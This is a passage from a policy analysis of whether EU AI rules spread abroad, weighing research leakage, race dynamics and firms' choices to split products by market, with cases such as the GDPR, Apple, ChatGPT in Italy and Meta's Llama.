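Marco Almada and Anca Radu, of the European University Institute in Florence, expect the AI Act to spread and consider that a problem. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), they argue that other governments may copy a law that protects fundamental rights poorly, and that the Act's spread would then undermine the EU's own aims.

The weakness comes from the limits on the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient legal basis by itself. It therefore based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product-safety law. In that kind of law, the size of a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Almada and Radu object that this formula doesn't suit harms to rights that can't be quantified, or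 practices that do little damage individually but more in combination. Companies usually check their own compliance, and private standards bodies fill in much of the detail, with little public involvement.

Almada and Radu acknowledge that states can go beyond copying the Act and protect fundamental rights directly, as some are doing, and that the Act's shortcomings matter less for some uses of AI. But they worry that the EU has also pushed the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, to model its AI convention on the Act, when the convention could have made up for some of the Act's gaps.

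Their argument is about rights and does not show that the Act is badly suited to catastrophic risks. Product-safety law exists to prevent physical harm, so it may suit dangerous models better than it suits discrimination. But it is also difficult to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a country that copied the EU's method would face the same difficulty.

### Whether regulation can keep up

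The Brussels Effect may also depend on how fast AI improves. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a slow scenario with a fast one. In the slow scenario, private companies release gradually better models and all five of Bradford's conditions hold. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race towards a sudden breakthrough that gives the winner almost everything.

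Three of the conditions fail in the fast scenario. The European market is too small to matter compared with the prize for winning the race. The EU lacks the capacity to regulate, because its member states would block rules that conflicted with their national interests and it has no diplomatic tools strong enough to alter a race between other countries. Developers slowed down by the rules would either move away or lose to competitors that had moved.

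The scenarios combine several assumptions, and in the discussion below the post its author concedes that they were a simplification and that rapid progress need not involve a race between governments. A commenter adds that executives and shareholders might come to worry about whether they can control their own systems, and welcome regulation at a reasonable cost. Developers may also need revenue from customers to pay for chips during rapid progress, and European customers would keep some influence for as long as that was true.

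The EU legislates slowly, which is a problem even without a race. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the postponed high-risk duties will start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Siegmann and Anderljung urged the EU to make the Act adaptable, and the draft already let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list within existing categories. That power would not have been enough for general-purpose models, which needed a separate chapter.

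## Does slowing part of AI research slow the whole?

If a government manages to slow the AI research it can reach, the effect on AI worldwide depends on how the work of different developers combines. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied the same problem for public goods, which benefit a whole community once they exist. The amount a community gets may be the sum of what its members provide, the largest single contribution (the "best-shot" rule) or the smallest (the "weakest-link" rule). Advanced AI may be a public danger rather than a good, but progress towards it could follow any of these rules.

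### Three ways to add up research

In the sum case, all research adds to one total and it doesn't matter who does it. Partial regulation then reduces the total by

s × r × (1 − λ)

where s is the covered share, r is the fraction by which the regulation cuts the research it covers, and λ is leakage as a fraction of that cut. If a government covers 5% of the world's research and halves it, with leakage of 20%, the total falls by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2%. With a covered share of 75%, it falls by 30%. The EU and the United States have roughly these shares of the world's AI chips, so the examples describe the two fairly well if research is spread in the same way.

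Leakage makes little difference for the small share, because the total would fall by only 2.5% even with no leakage, and by at most 5% under a complete ban.

If progress is proportional to research, a 2% cut in research would delay work that would have taken 24 months by about two weeks, and a 30% cut would delay it by about ten months. Returns to research probably diminish, which would shorten both delays. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a formal model of two countries that might agree to pause AI, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, the delays shrink to about a week and just under five months.

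Under the best-shot rule, only the first developer to reach a given capability counts. Hirshleifer expected this rule to apply when any contributor might win a single prize of overwhelming importance, which is how many people picture the race to superintelligence. Suppose the leader would finish in 24 months and the runner-up in 30. If regulation slows the leader to 36 months, the runner-up finishes first and the result arrives six months late. Slowing only the developers behind the leader would not delay the result. Real finishing dates are uncertain, though, so a laggard has a small chance of winning, and slowing it would remove that chance.

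Under the weakest-link rule, one indispensable input limits how fast everyone can progress. A country with very little AI research could therefore matter a great deal if it supplied that input, and chipmaking equipment is the obvious candidate. The rule applies only where a contributor can block everyone else's progress. A good European laboratory usually can't, because other laboratories could do similar work.

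Safety may follow a different rule from progress. The world is only as safe from the kind of catastrophe MIRI fears as its least careful developer makes it, whereas harms such as fraud add up across many models. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less when the weakest link determines its level than when contributions add up. Developers might therefore take more care voluntarily, but only if they all believed that a single failure could ruin everyone.

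### When followers learn from the leader

Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and study its released models, which the best-shot example leaves out. If the runner-up depends on the leader's ideas, slowing the leader to 36 months also pushes the runner-up past 30. The delay is then between six and twelve months, and reaches twelve only if the runner-up can do nothing but copy the leader.

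Gan's model describes this flow of ideas, which economists call diffusion. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. In the simplest version, a follower catches a leader that has stopped after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap, δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

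For the main example Gan borrowed two numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. Both can be true only if the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. The 12 months are therefore an assumption, and the 81% follows from it without any direct measurement. Gan also varied the follower's dependence on the leader while keeping the six-month lag:

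| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Months to catch a leader that halts |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 |
| 0%, and the follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 |

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed when both are at the same capability on the same date, so the leader can slow down a lot before it loses first place. Its lead still shrinks, leaving it less time to react if it later has to stop.

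All this makes regulating the leader more effective than the simple best-shot example suggests, but it adds much less to the influence of a government that can only slow a follower. Ideas from a European university can speed up an American developer, so suppressing them would slow the frontier a little, but the leader depends less on European followers than they do on it.

### Which case AI resembles

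On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months in 2026.

Others give different figures. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China's best models lagged by several months or more. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's latest AI Index found that the two countries' top models differed in performance by only 2.7%, but a difference in test scores doesn't translate directly into months.

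The choice of tests also affects how large the gap between Chinese and American models appears. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weights model, and published its results on 35 benchmarks that the company had chosen. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 outperformed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Comparisons of released models also miss anything that developers keep for internal use, so the gap in research could be wider than the gap in products.

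The size of the United States' lead over China in AI suggests that ideas flow to followers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which should give it a lead of one to two years. Most measurements put the actual lead below that. The essay attributes the difference to each country's advances soon reaching the other, through ordinary diffusion or theft. Smuggled chips could also explain part of it.

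Frontier AI therefore looks closest to the best-shot case, with a strong flow of ideas from the leaders. A few American developers determine when a capability first appears, and others reproduce it within months. If all the American developers stopped while the Chinese ones carried on, the frontier would not advance for about seven months, or perhaps twice as long if Chinese developers depend on American ideas as heavily as Gan assumes. Slowing one American company would have less effect, because several others are close behind. Slowing research inside the EU would barely change when new capabilities appear, and the 2% from the sum case is probably too high. The UK has more influence than the EU because of Google DeepMind.

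These estimates apply to rules about research on a government's own territory. Rules about sales apply instead to the revenue a developer earns there, and their effect depends on whether the developer changes the model for all users or only local ones.

The best-shot picture may also put too much weight on being first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of formal models, criticizes most existing work for this, noting that several AI systems may coexist and that institutions and markets can reward cooperation between developers. If what matters is how millions of people use many different models, contributions add up, and covering 5% has 5% of the effect of covering everything.

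Partial regulation can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI, a specialist that adapts it to one field, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. When the minimum is weak and applies only to the specialist, the final product can be less safe than with no regulation, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. This happened in two of the three fields in a worked example. The result matters for governments that host little AI development because the businesses that use AI are the easiest for them to regulate. It holds only if the developer would have invested in safety without regulation. Because the result concerns weak rules, it also supports making them stricter or extending them to the developer.

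### Where suppressed research might go

Nobody seems to have estimated leakage for AI research, so the 20% used above is a guess. Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. When one region limits its emissions, its steel and cement producers may lose business to competitors abroad. The region also buys less coal and oil, which makes them cheaper for everyone else. Carbon leakage is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere, divided by the cut in the region that acted.

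*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean fell to 6% where regions also taxed the carbon in their imports. Larger coalitions had less leakage. For a 20% cut in emissions, the paper estimated leakage of 17% if Europe acted alone, 12% if most rich countries joined and 10% if China joined them, though the margins of error overlap.

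A later review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found higher modelled leakage, with a mean of 27% and a range from −8% to 90%. Leakage can be negative when cleaner technology spreads abroad, and AI safety techniques might spread in the same way. Estimated leakage fell by almost five percentage points for each additional ten percentage points of world emissions that the policy covered. A small jurisdiction therefore covers less of the activity and probably also loses a larger share of what it suppresses to other countries.

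Leakage measured after policies took effect is mostly lower. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) found median leakage of about 3% in data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The mean was 14%, because leakage was much higher in some places, including small open economies. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of carbon trading on international trade in goods. This may be partly because the EU had protected its most exposed industries with free emission permits. But companies moved investment away from regulated regions, even under Chinese pilot schemes with an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

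The finding on investment is the most relevant to AI, because AI developers are still deciding where to put most of their future data centres and research teams. Existing cement plants, by contrast, stay where they are when a new rule takes effect. Leakage could also be far higher for AI than in the climate models if chip factories already sell all they can make. A chip that a European developer doesn't buy would then go to another customer, and nearly all the suppressed computing would reappear elsewhere. With leakage of 90%, halving research in places that do 5% of the world's total would reduce that total by only 0.25%. Such high leakage is less likely when a policy covers most of the world, because fewer places remain to absorb the work.

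Companies don't always move a regulated activity abroad when they could. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model a company's choice between obeying a rule, leaving the market, and moving the activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Moving is cheapest for digital products. For example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and then offered the service in Europe. But Lancieri and colleagues consider such evasion relatively rare, partly because companies know a government can respond by extending its law to activities abroad.

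### Technologies that regulation held back

Regulation in one country has sometimes slowed a technology everywhere, which is somewhat encouraging. The best-known example is nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Regulation then made new plants uneconomical, and nuclear power has supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s. No American reactor begun after 1978 came into operation until 2023.

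Other countries kept building reactors, but mostly to designs from before 1970. Even China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that an American laboratory ran from 1965 to 1969. Some writers on AI policy conclude that American regulation held back nuclear innovation worldwide. They argue that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it is hard to rebuild abroad. The nuclear case is less clear than they suggest, because accidents and cheap fossil fuels also hurt the industry in many countries.

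Medicine provides similar cases. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) notes that the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries, but the Russian and Chinese vaccines were less effective. Looser rules had not drawn the best research away from the West.

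For a government outside the frontier, the important question is who held each technology back.

| Technology | Source of the restraint | Its position in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | United States | Leading country |
| Strep A vaccines | United States | Leading country |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Western countries | Leading group |
| Geoengineering | Scientists and activists | Much of the research community |
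| Genetic modification of humans | Many countries, including China | Nearly the whole field |
| Biological weapons | Countries that signed treaties | Nearly all countries, though the Soviet Union cheated |

No country with a small share of the research slowed the field by itself in any of these cases. The cases support the claim that American regulation could slow AI worldwide, and they are consistent with low leakage when the leading country acts. They are not evidence that the EU could slow AI worldwide by restricting its own laboratories.

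AI may also be harder to hold back than these technologies. Researchers can work remotely, anyone can copy finished software, and powerful AI promises large profits. Optimists reply that laws can follow researchers wherever they live and that most proposals regulate chips, which are harder to hide. They also used to argue that politicians could not tell AI's economic promise from ordinary hype, but that argument is weaker now that the largest technology companies are spending so heavily on AI.

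Critics of a lasting halt doubt that ordinary regulation could maintain it. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, and Nora Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. Research could move to countries without such rules, and better algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a personal computer. Defenders of a pause answer that algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent left the field.

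Part of the dispute is about the length of the delay. Barnett accepted that existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, roughly as long as the historical restraints have lasted, but thought a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Partial regulation aims at much shorter delays. Grace criticises treating a rule as worthless unless it stops every dangerous project, because real effects are a matter of degree. By that reasoning, a two-week delay has some value, though only a small amount.

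### The race argument

A common objection to slowing the leader is that a less careful rival will win. Grace replies that this depends on how dangerous the prize is. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. Grace then imagines a race to build AI in which building costs 1 unit and carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, a loss of 10 to both sides. If the world survives and only one side has built AI, it takes 10 from the other. The first player's average results are:

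| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so both could hold back if they trusted each other to do so. With these payoffs, racing is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice when it is above 90%. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows that two people can disagree about racing only because they disagree about the danger.

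The objection also assumes that safety rules delay the leader a lot. The Astral Codex Ten essay put the cost of the testing required by current American bills at about $25 million for a model that might cost $25–75 billion to train. Staff at AI companies thought the total burden, including delay, might be closer to 1% of training costs, and the essay adds another 1% for the next round of rules. Together these would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to a 9.8-fold one. If a tenfold advantage puts the leader one to two years ahead, and that lead depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage, the leader loses three to six days. Stricter measures could cause much longer delays. A mandatory two-month wait before training the next model would delay the leader by up to two months, even if it cost little money.

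Slowing the leader can reduce or increase the danger, depending on how a government slows it. In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If the leader instead caps its risk each month, the chance rises to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, and gives an unrestrained follower time to catch up.

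These numbers are illustrative and assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. In Gan's example of a 24-month pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the danger lasts until the follower also finishes.

Falling behind may make a developer less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which helped them catch up. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't show how company executives would behave, but this one suggests that regulating one competitor may change the conduct of both.

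The race argument is strongest against rules that bind only the leading country's companies. A condition on sales in Europe would apply to both American and Chinese developers, though it would put more pressure on whichever earned more there.

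## Do firms change a product everywhere, or only where the rule applies?

Developers that sell AI in Europe don't have to follow EU rules elsewhere. They can keep a separate version for Europe, launch there later or not at all. Technology companies have done all of these in response to EU law, and Apple has done most of them.

### The company's choice

Suppose a company would earn a profit of E in the regulated market and R everywhere else, before it pays for compliance. Making every copy of its product comply costs g. Making only the copies for the regulated market comply costs a smaller amount, l, but the company then pays a further v to maintain a second version. If it leaves the regulated market, it pays nothing and loses E. With E = 20, R = 80, g = 3 and l = 1, its total profit is:

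| Choice | Formula | Profit if v = 5 | Profit if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compliant version | E + R − g | 97 | 97 |
| Two versions | E + R − l − v | 94 | 98 |
| Leave the market | R | 80 | 80 |

A single version is the best choice when its cost, g, is less than both E and the cost of keeping two versions, l + v. When v is 5, g is 3, l + v is 6 and E is 20, so the firm sells a single version everywhere. When v is 1, keeping two versions costs only 2, so customers elsewhere keep the old product.

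The size of the regulated market does not affect the choice between one version and two, because E adds the same amount to the profit from each. If E were 40, the company with v = 1 would still keep two versions. A large market gives a government the power to make companies comply inside its borders, but they will extend the change to other customers only if doing so (g − l, or 2 in this example) costs less than maintaining a second version. A company may leave a small market rather than comply. If E were 2 and v were 5, it would earn 79 with one version, 76 with two and 80 by leaving.

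These costs go beyond engineering. If a rule removes a feature that customers elsewhere like, g includes the lost sales. If those customers prefer the compliant product, g shrinks and may even become a gain. The cost of a second version includes telling customers apart, which is usually easy when the rule depends on where they are but much harder when it depends on nationality, as it did in the American export order to Anthropic.

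A firm can also launch late in Europe, which loses less profit than staying out entirely. Suppose that the profits in the example arrive evenly over two years and that compliance takes six months. Holding the product back everywhere until it complies would forfeit a quarter of the 100, or 25. Launching on time elsewhere and six months late in Europe would forfeit only 5. A rule that takes a long time to satisfy may therefore delay a European launch even if compliance costs little money.

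A company's reason for selling one version everywhere also matters. Jens Frankenreiter, a legal scholar, distinguishes companies that do so to avoid the cost of making different versions from those that expect to gain customers or good publicity. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), he imagines a manufacturer of plastic widgets that must use steel in one of its two markets. If making both kinds is too expensive, customers in the other market also get steel widgets, even though they would have preferred cheaper plastic ones. This mechanism spreads strict rules whether or not they are good. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter notes that it could lead a company like Google to censor speech worldwide.

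### Websites after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, and researchers have since measured its influence on companies elsewhere. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before that date to six months after. They counted how many outside companies' servers each site contacted when a page loaded, usually to fetch advertisements, videos or tools for measuring traffic. Each contact can reveal something about the visitor. Some servers also place cookies, small files that let them recognise the device again.

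The GDPR applies to a website if either the site or its visitors are in the EU. Peukert and colleagues used company and domain records to locate each site's owner, and web addresses, languages and traffic figures to identify its audience. About 62% of the sites had both an owner and an audience outside the EU, so the law did not cover them. If those sites changed too, that would suggest a de facto Brussels Effect.

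| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside servers contacted | Change in those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

These are immediate changes, after allowing for the trends before and after the date. Sites outside the law's reach cut back by less than a third as much as European sites with European visitors. By mid-November 2018, they were contacting far more outside servers than just before the law took effect. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell in all four groups, possibly because Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox had begun blocking many tracking cookies.

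Peukert and colleagues point out that the GDPR left companies outside the EU unsure whether it applied to them. Some may have cut back as a precaution and relaxed once they felt safer. The law could also have influenced any website, so there was no unaffected group to compare against, and other events around the same date may explain part of the drop. Still, the study is good evidence for a small effect outside the EU, at least for a few months.

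To study what companies promised their customers, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites roughly every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, policies on American and other non-EU sites became 16.7% longer, while those on European sites grew by 59.6%. Longer policies don't necessarily give people more rights, so he also had a random sample checked by hand for nine things that the GDPR requires, such as a right to have personal data erased.

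Of the 150 sites in that sample run from outside the EU, 52 met more than half of the nine requirements for European customers by October 2018, but only 10 did so for American customers. On average, the sites met 2.98 requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Most of the sites that improved their policies had taken active steps to keep some of the new rights from Americans.

Some firms treated users differently depending on where they were. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites but not on its American one. WhatsApp posted a new policy for Germany that explained users' GDPR rights at length, but kept its 2016 policy in the United States. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, which reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Airbnb at first let any customer ask it to erase their data, but in January 2019 it limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions".

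Google and Facebook, the usual examples of the Brussels Effect, gave essentially the same new policy to everyone. But Facebook asked Europeans to opt in to facial recognition while turning it on automatically for many Americans. A large company can make a global promise and still treat users differently by region on a feature it values.

Frankenreiter also tested whether companies had chosen a single standard because of the cost of differentiation. Much of that cost doesn't depend on a website's size, so small websites should have been more likely to treat everyone alike. But among 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to apply a single standard. He suggests that some wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. A regulator can rely less on that motive than on cost, because the motive disappears when customers stop caring about privacy.

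In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) compared policies on companies' American and European sites and found that 75% of the companies used the same one for both. They consider this consistent with companies avoiding the cost of following different standards. Their result seems to contradict the earlier finding, but both can be true if many companies publish a single policy and limit some of its clauses to Europeans. Pinterest, for example, would count as having the same policy everywhere, although its American users had fewer rights.

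Frankenreiter's results probably also differ from those of Peukert and colleagues because they measured different things. When a company removes an advertising tool from its website's code, the tool disappears for every visitor unless the company builds a way to switch it back on for some of them. But a company can limit a legal right to Europeans by writing one sentence. Frankenreiter suggests that rules affecting the basic structure of a digital product may spread further than rules about customers' rights. Whether an AI rule spreads may therefore depend on which part of the product it changes.

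### Solder, charging ports and app stores

Physical products are often harder to make in separate versions for different markets. Since July 2006 the EU has restricted lead and five other hazardous substances in most electrical and electronic equipment. Manufacturers had been using a tin–lead solder that melts at 183°C to join components to circuit boards. The common lead-free replacements melt at about 217°C, so boards and components have to withstand more heat. A factory that uses both kinds of solder also has to keep them apart. Most large makers of consumer electronics switched their worldwide production to lead-free solder. A second version would have required a parallel supply chain, so v in the example was large, while lead-free solder added little to the cost of each device.

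Apple has changed some products everywhere and others only where a rule applied. A 2022 EU law required new phones sold there from 28 December 2024 to have a USB-C charging port. Apple replaced its Lightning port with USB-C on every iPhone 15 model in September 2023, including those it sold in the United States. It already used USB-C on laptops and iPads, so it might have switched eventually without the law. But once the law was passed, keeping Lightning outside the EU would have meant making phones with two kinds of port, which would have complicated production and accessory sales.

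Six months later, Apple changed the iPhone only for users in the EU. To comply with the Digital Markets Act, it let them install apps from rival app stores and use browsers built on other companies' engines. Its software checks a user's location and account country to determine whether these options are available. After Japan passed a similar law, Apple allowed rival app stores there too, in December 2025, on terms written for Japan.

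A second version cost Apple little because the change was in software. A global change would have been expensive, because Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on many App Store purchases and would have put some of that income at risk everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that much of the Digital Markets Act would have no strong de facto effect abroad, because offering a separate version in the EU would cost companies relatively little.

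Whether a company splits its product may also affect how it lobbies. Companies that comply everywhere may lobby for similar laws at home. Almada (2025) warns in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that businesses may instead use their influence against the EU's interests if they find its rules too burdensome or can deal with them by selling a different version in the EU.

### Changes to chatbots

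Italy provided an early test for AI. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, then reopened it on 28 April after making several changes.

Some of the changes applied only in Italy, where returning users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. Others covered Europe, including a form that let people object to OpenAI using their personal data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI also published a notice for people everywhere about the personal data it used in training. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI had let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which also kept their new conversations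 out of training.

The switch is the best candidate for a global effect, but Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company had been working on it for months and that it did not result from the Italian ban. She had a reason to say so, because a company that admits to yielding invites more orders from regulators. The timing suggests that the ban may at least have influenced when OpenAI released the switch.

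The Garante got OpenAI to add notices, forms and age checks, none of which required retraining the model. OpenAI told the regulator that it was not yet technically possible to correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete the information instead. OpenAI made the changes in four weeks. It had more than the Italian market at stake, because other European data protection authorities had begun to coordinate their own inquiries into ChatGPT.

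The Chinese developer DeepSeek reacted differently when the Garante asked about its chatbot in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, and the Garante then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and charged little for access to its models, so it had much less profit to lose in Italy than OpenAI did.

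A dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led to both global and local changes. In January 2026 users of the social network X were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. X then announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing for users in any country. But it stopped users from generating new images of real people in such clothing only in countries where this was illegal.

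Britain can't take sole credit for the global restriction, because California's attorney general was also investigating. The local restriction shows how precisely a company can vary a single model's behaviour from place to place. X could leave the model unchanged and block certain requests according to the user's location.

### Late launches and withheld models

In July 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It objected mainly to uncertainty about data protection law and training on Europeans' posts, rather than to the AI Act. It still planned to release the models in the UK, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR. Meta's decision apparently depended more on how it expected regulators to apply the law than on the law's text.

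Meta publishes the files of its Llama models for others to use, so it carried out the decision through the licence. The Llama 3.2 licence of September 2024 did not give people living in the EU, or companies based mainly there, any rights to the multimodal models. They could still use the text-only models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which covered the whole family because all its models were multimodal.

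Even this exit was partial, because the licence let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with the models. The main losers were European developers and researchers. Meta gave Llama away, so it lost little direct income by excluding them. Its AI assistant was worth more to Meta because it was part of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which earn advertising revenue in Europe. Meta brought the assistant to the EU about 18 months after its American launch. At first it offered Europeans only text features, and it said it had not trained the models behind them on data from its EU users.

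Other companies have delayed products for shorter periods:

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 |
| Google's AI summaries in search | May 2024 | March 2025, in some countries |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 |

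OpenAI also left the EU, Switzerland and the UK out of the January 2026 launch of ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. The same month, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, but said the EU would get it some weeks later because of regional requirements. European rules can therefore delay protective features as well as risky ones.

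The law does not explain every delay. Companies often start in English and add other languages later, and computing power may be scarce when a product is new. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for holding back both products in the table, but it was also campaigning against that law. Legal uncertainty is still probably part of the explanation. The London law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in a September briefing that many of the issues most important to AI providers under the AI Act remained unclear.

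In most of these cases the product reached Europe within a year, which fits the view that companies won't give up such a large market for long. But the delays did not improve safety elsewhere. Users in the United States got the product on the original date, and there is no sign that European rules had changed it for them.

### Can developers split a frontier model?

None of these cases required a developer to train a model differently for Europe. People disagree about whether EU law will require this for frontier models, and about what developers would do if it did.

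Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in an April 2026 essay, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, that companies can vary AI compliance by market more easily than data protection. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning, companies rebuilt how they collected, stored and processed data to follow the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Under the AI Act, the trained model can stay the same in every market while the risk assessments and disclosures differ. A developer could give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. This would cost little, because the expensive part is building the model.

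M. V. Iradukunda reached a different conclusion about the Code of Practice in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model itself rather than to the products built with it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for developers that sign it.

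The two disagree less about frontier models than this suggests. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph makes an exception for them because the EU's rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks those rules could shape what developers do, but only if the EU specifies them early enough. A developer that has finished training is more likely to look for a fix it can add afterwards. The two still disagree about whether the Code already requires changes to the model or mostly requires developers to document what they do.

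Frankenreiter found that many American companies kept weaker privacy terms for Americans after the GDPR. This weakens one of Christoph's premises but supports his conclusion. If companies could vary their privacy terms by place, they should find it at least as easy to provide documents about an AI model only where a rule requires them.

A rule about the model can still have only local effects, even though Iradukunda is right that a second frontier model would be expensive. A rule about training data would probably change every copy. But if a rule required the model to refuse certain requests, a developer could either train every copy to refuse or put a filter in front of the European service, as X did with Grok. A filter would be easier to leave out elsewhere, and the developer would have more reason to do so if it annoyed paying customers.

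Testing falls in between. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, the results are relevant everywhere, and it can't easily ignore evidence that the model helps people make weapons. But it could release the model in the United States before finishing the European tests. It might do so because, by the earlier calculation, a worldwide delay costs much more than a European one. The EU's tests would then protect Americans only if the developer later fixed the model for everyone.

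Protection against theft of the model's files is harder to confine to Europe. A thief needs only one copy, so if a developer secured its European servers but left its American ones exposed, the model could still be stolen. Securing only the European servers might satisfy a badly written rule, but not one that required the developer to keep the model itself from being stolen.

The EU may still have some influence through the documents it requires from developers. In the essay *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) describes a developer's choice between preparing a safety report for Europe alone and preparing one that regulators elsewhere could also use. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary that states which version of the model was tested, what access evaluators had, what methods they used and what dangers they looked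 for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the tests without repeating them. If every government designs its own form, the developer may have to prepare five different reports.

In the terms of the worked example, Christoph wants to bring the extra cost of using European documents elsewhere below the cost of keeping separate ones. He expects this to work best in countries that import AI, because countries with their own AI industries may prefer to develop local testing expertise. Better documents could help foreign governments notice a dangerous model, but would not by themselves make a developer change it.

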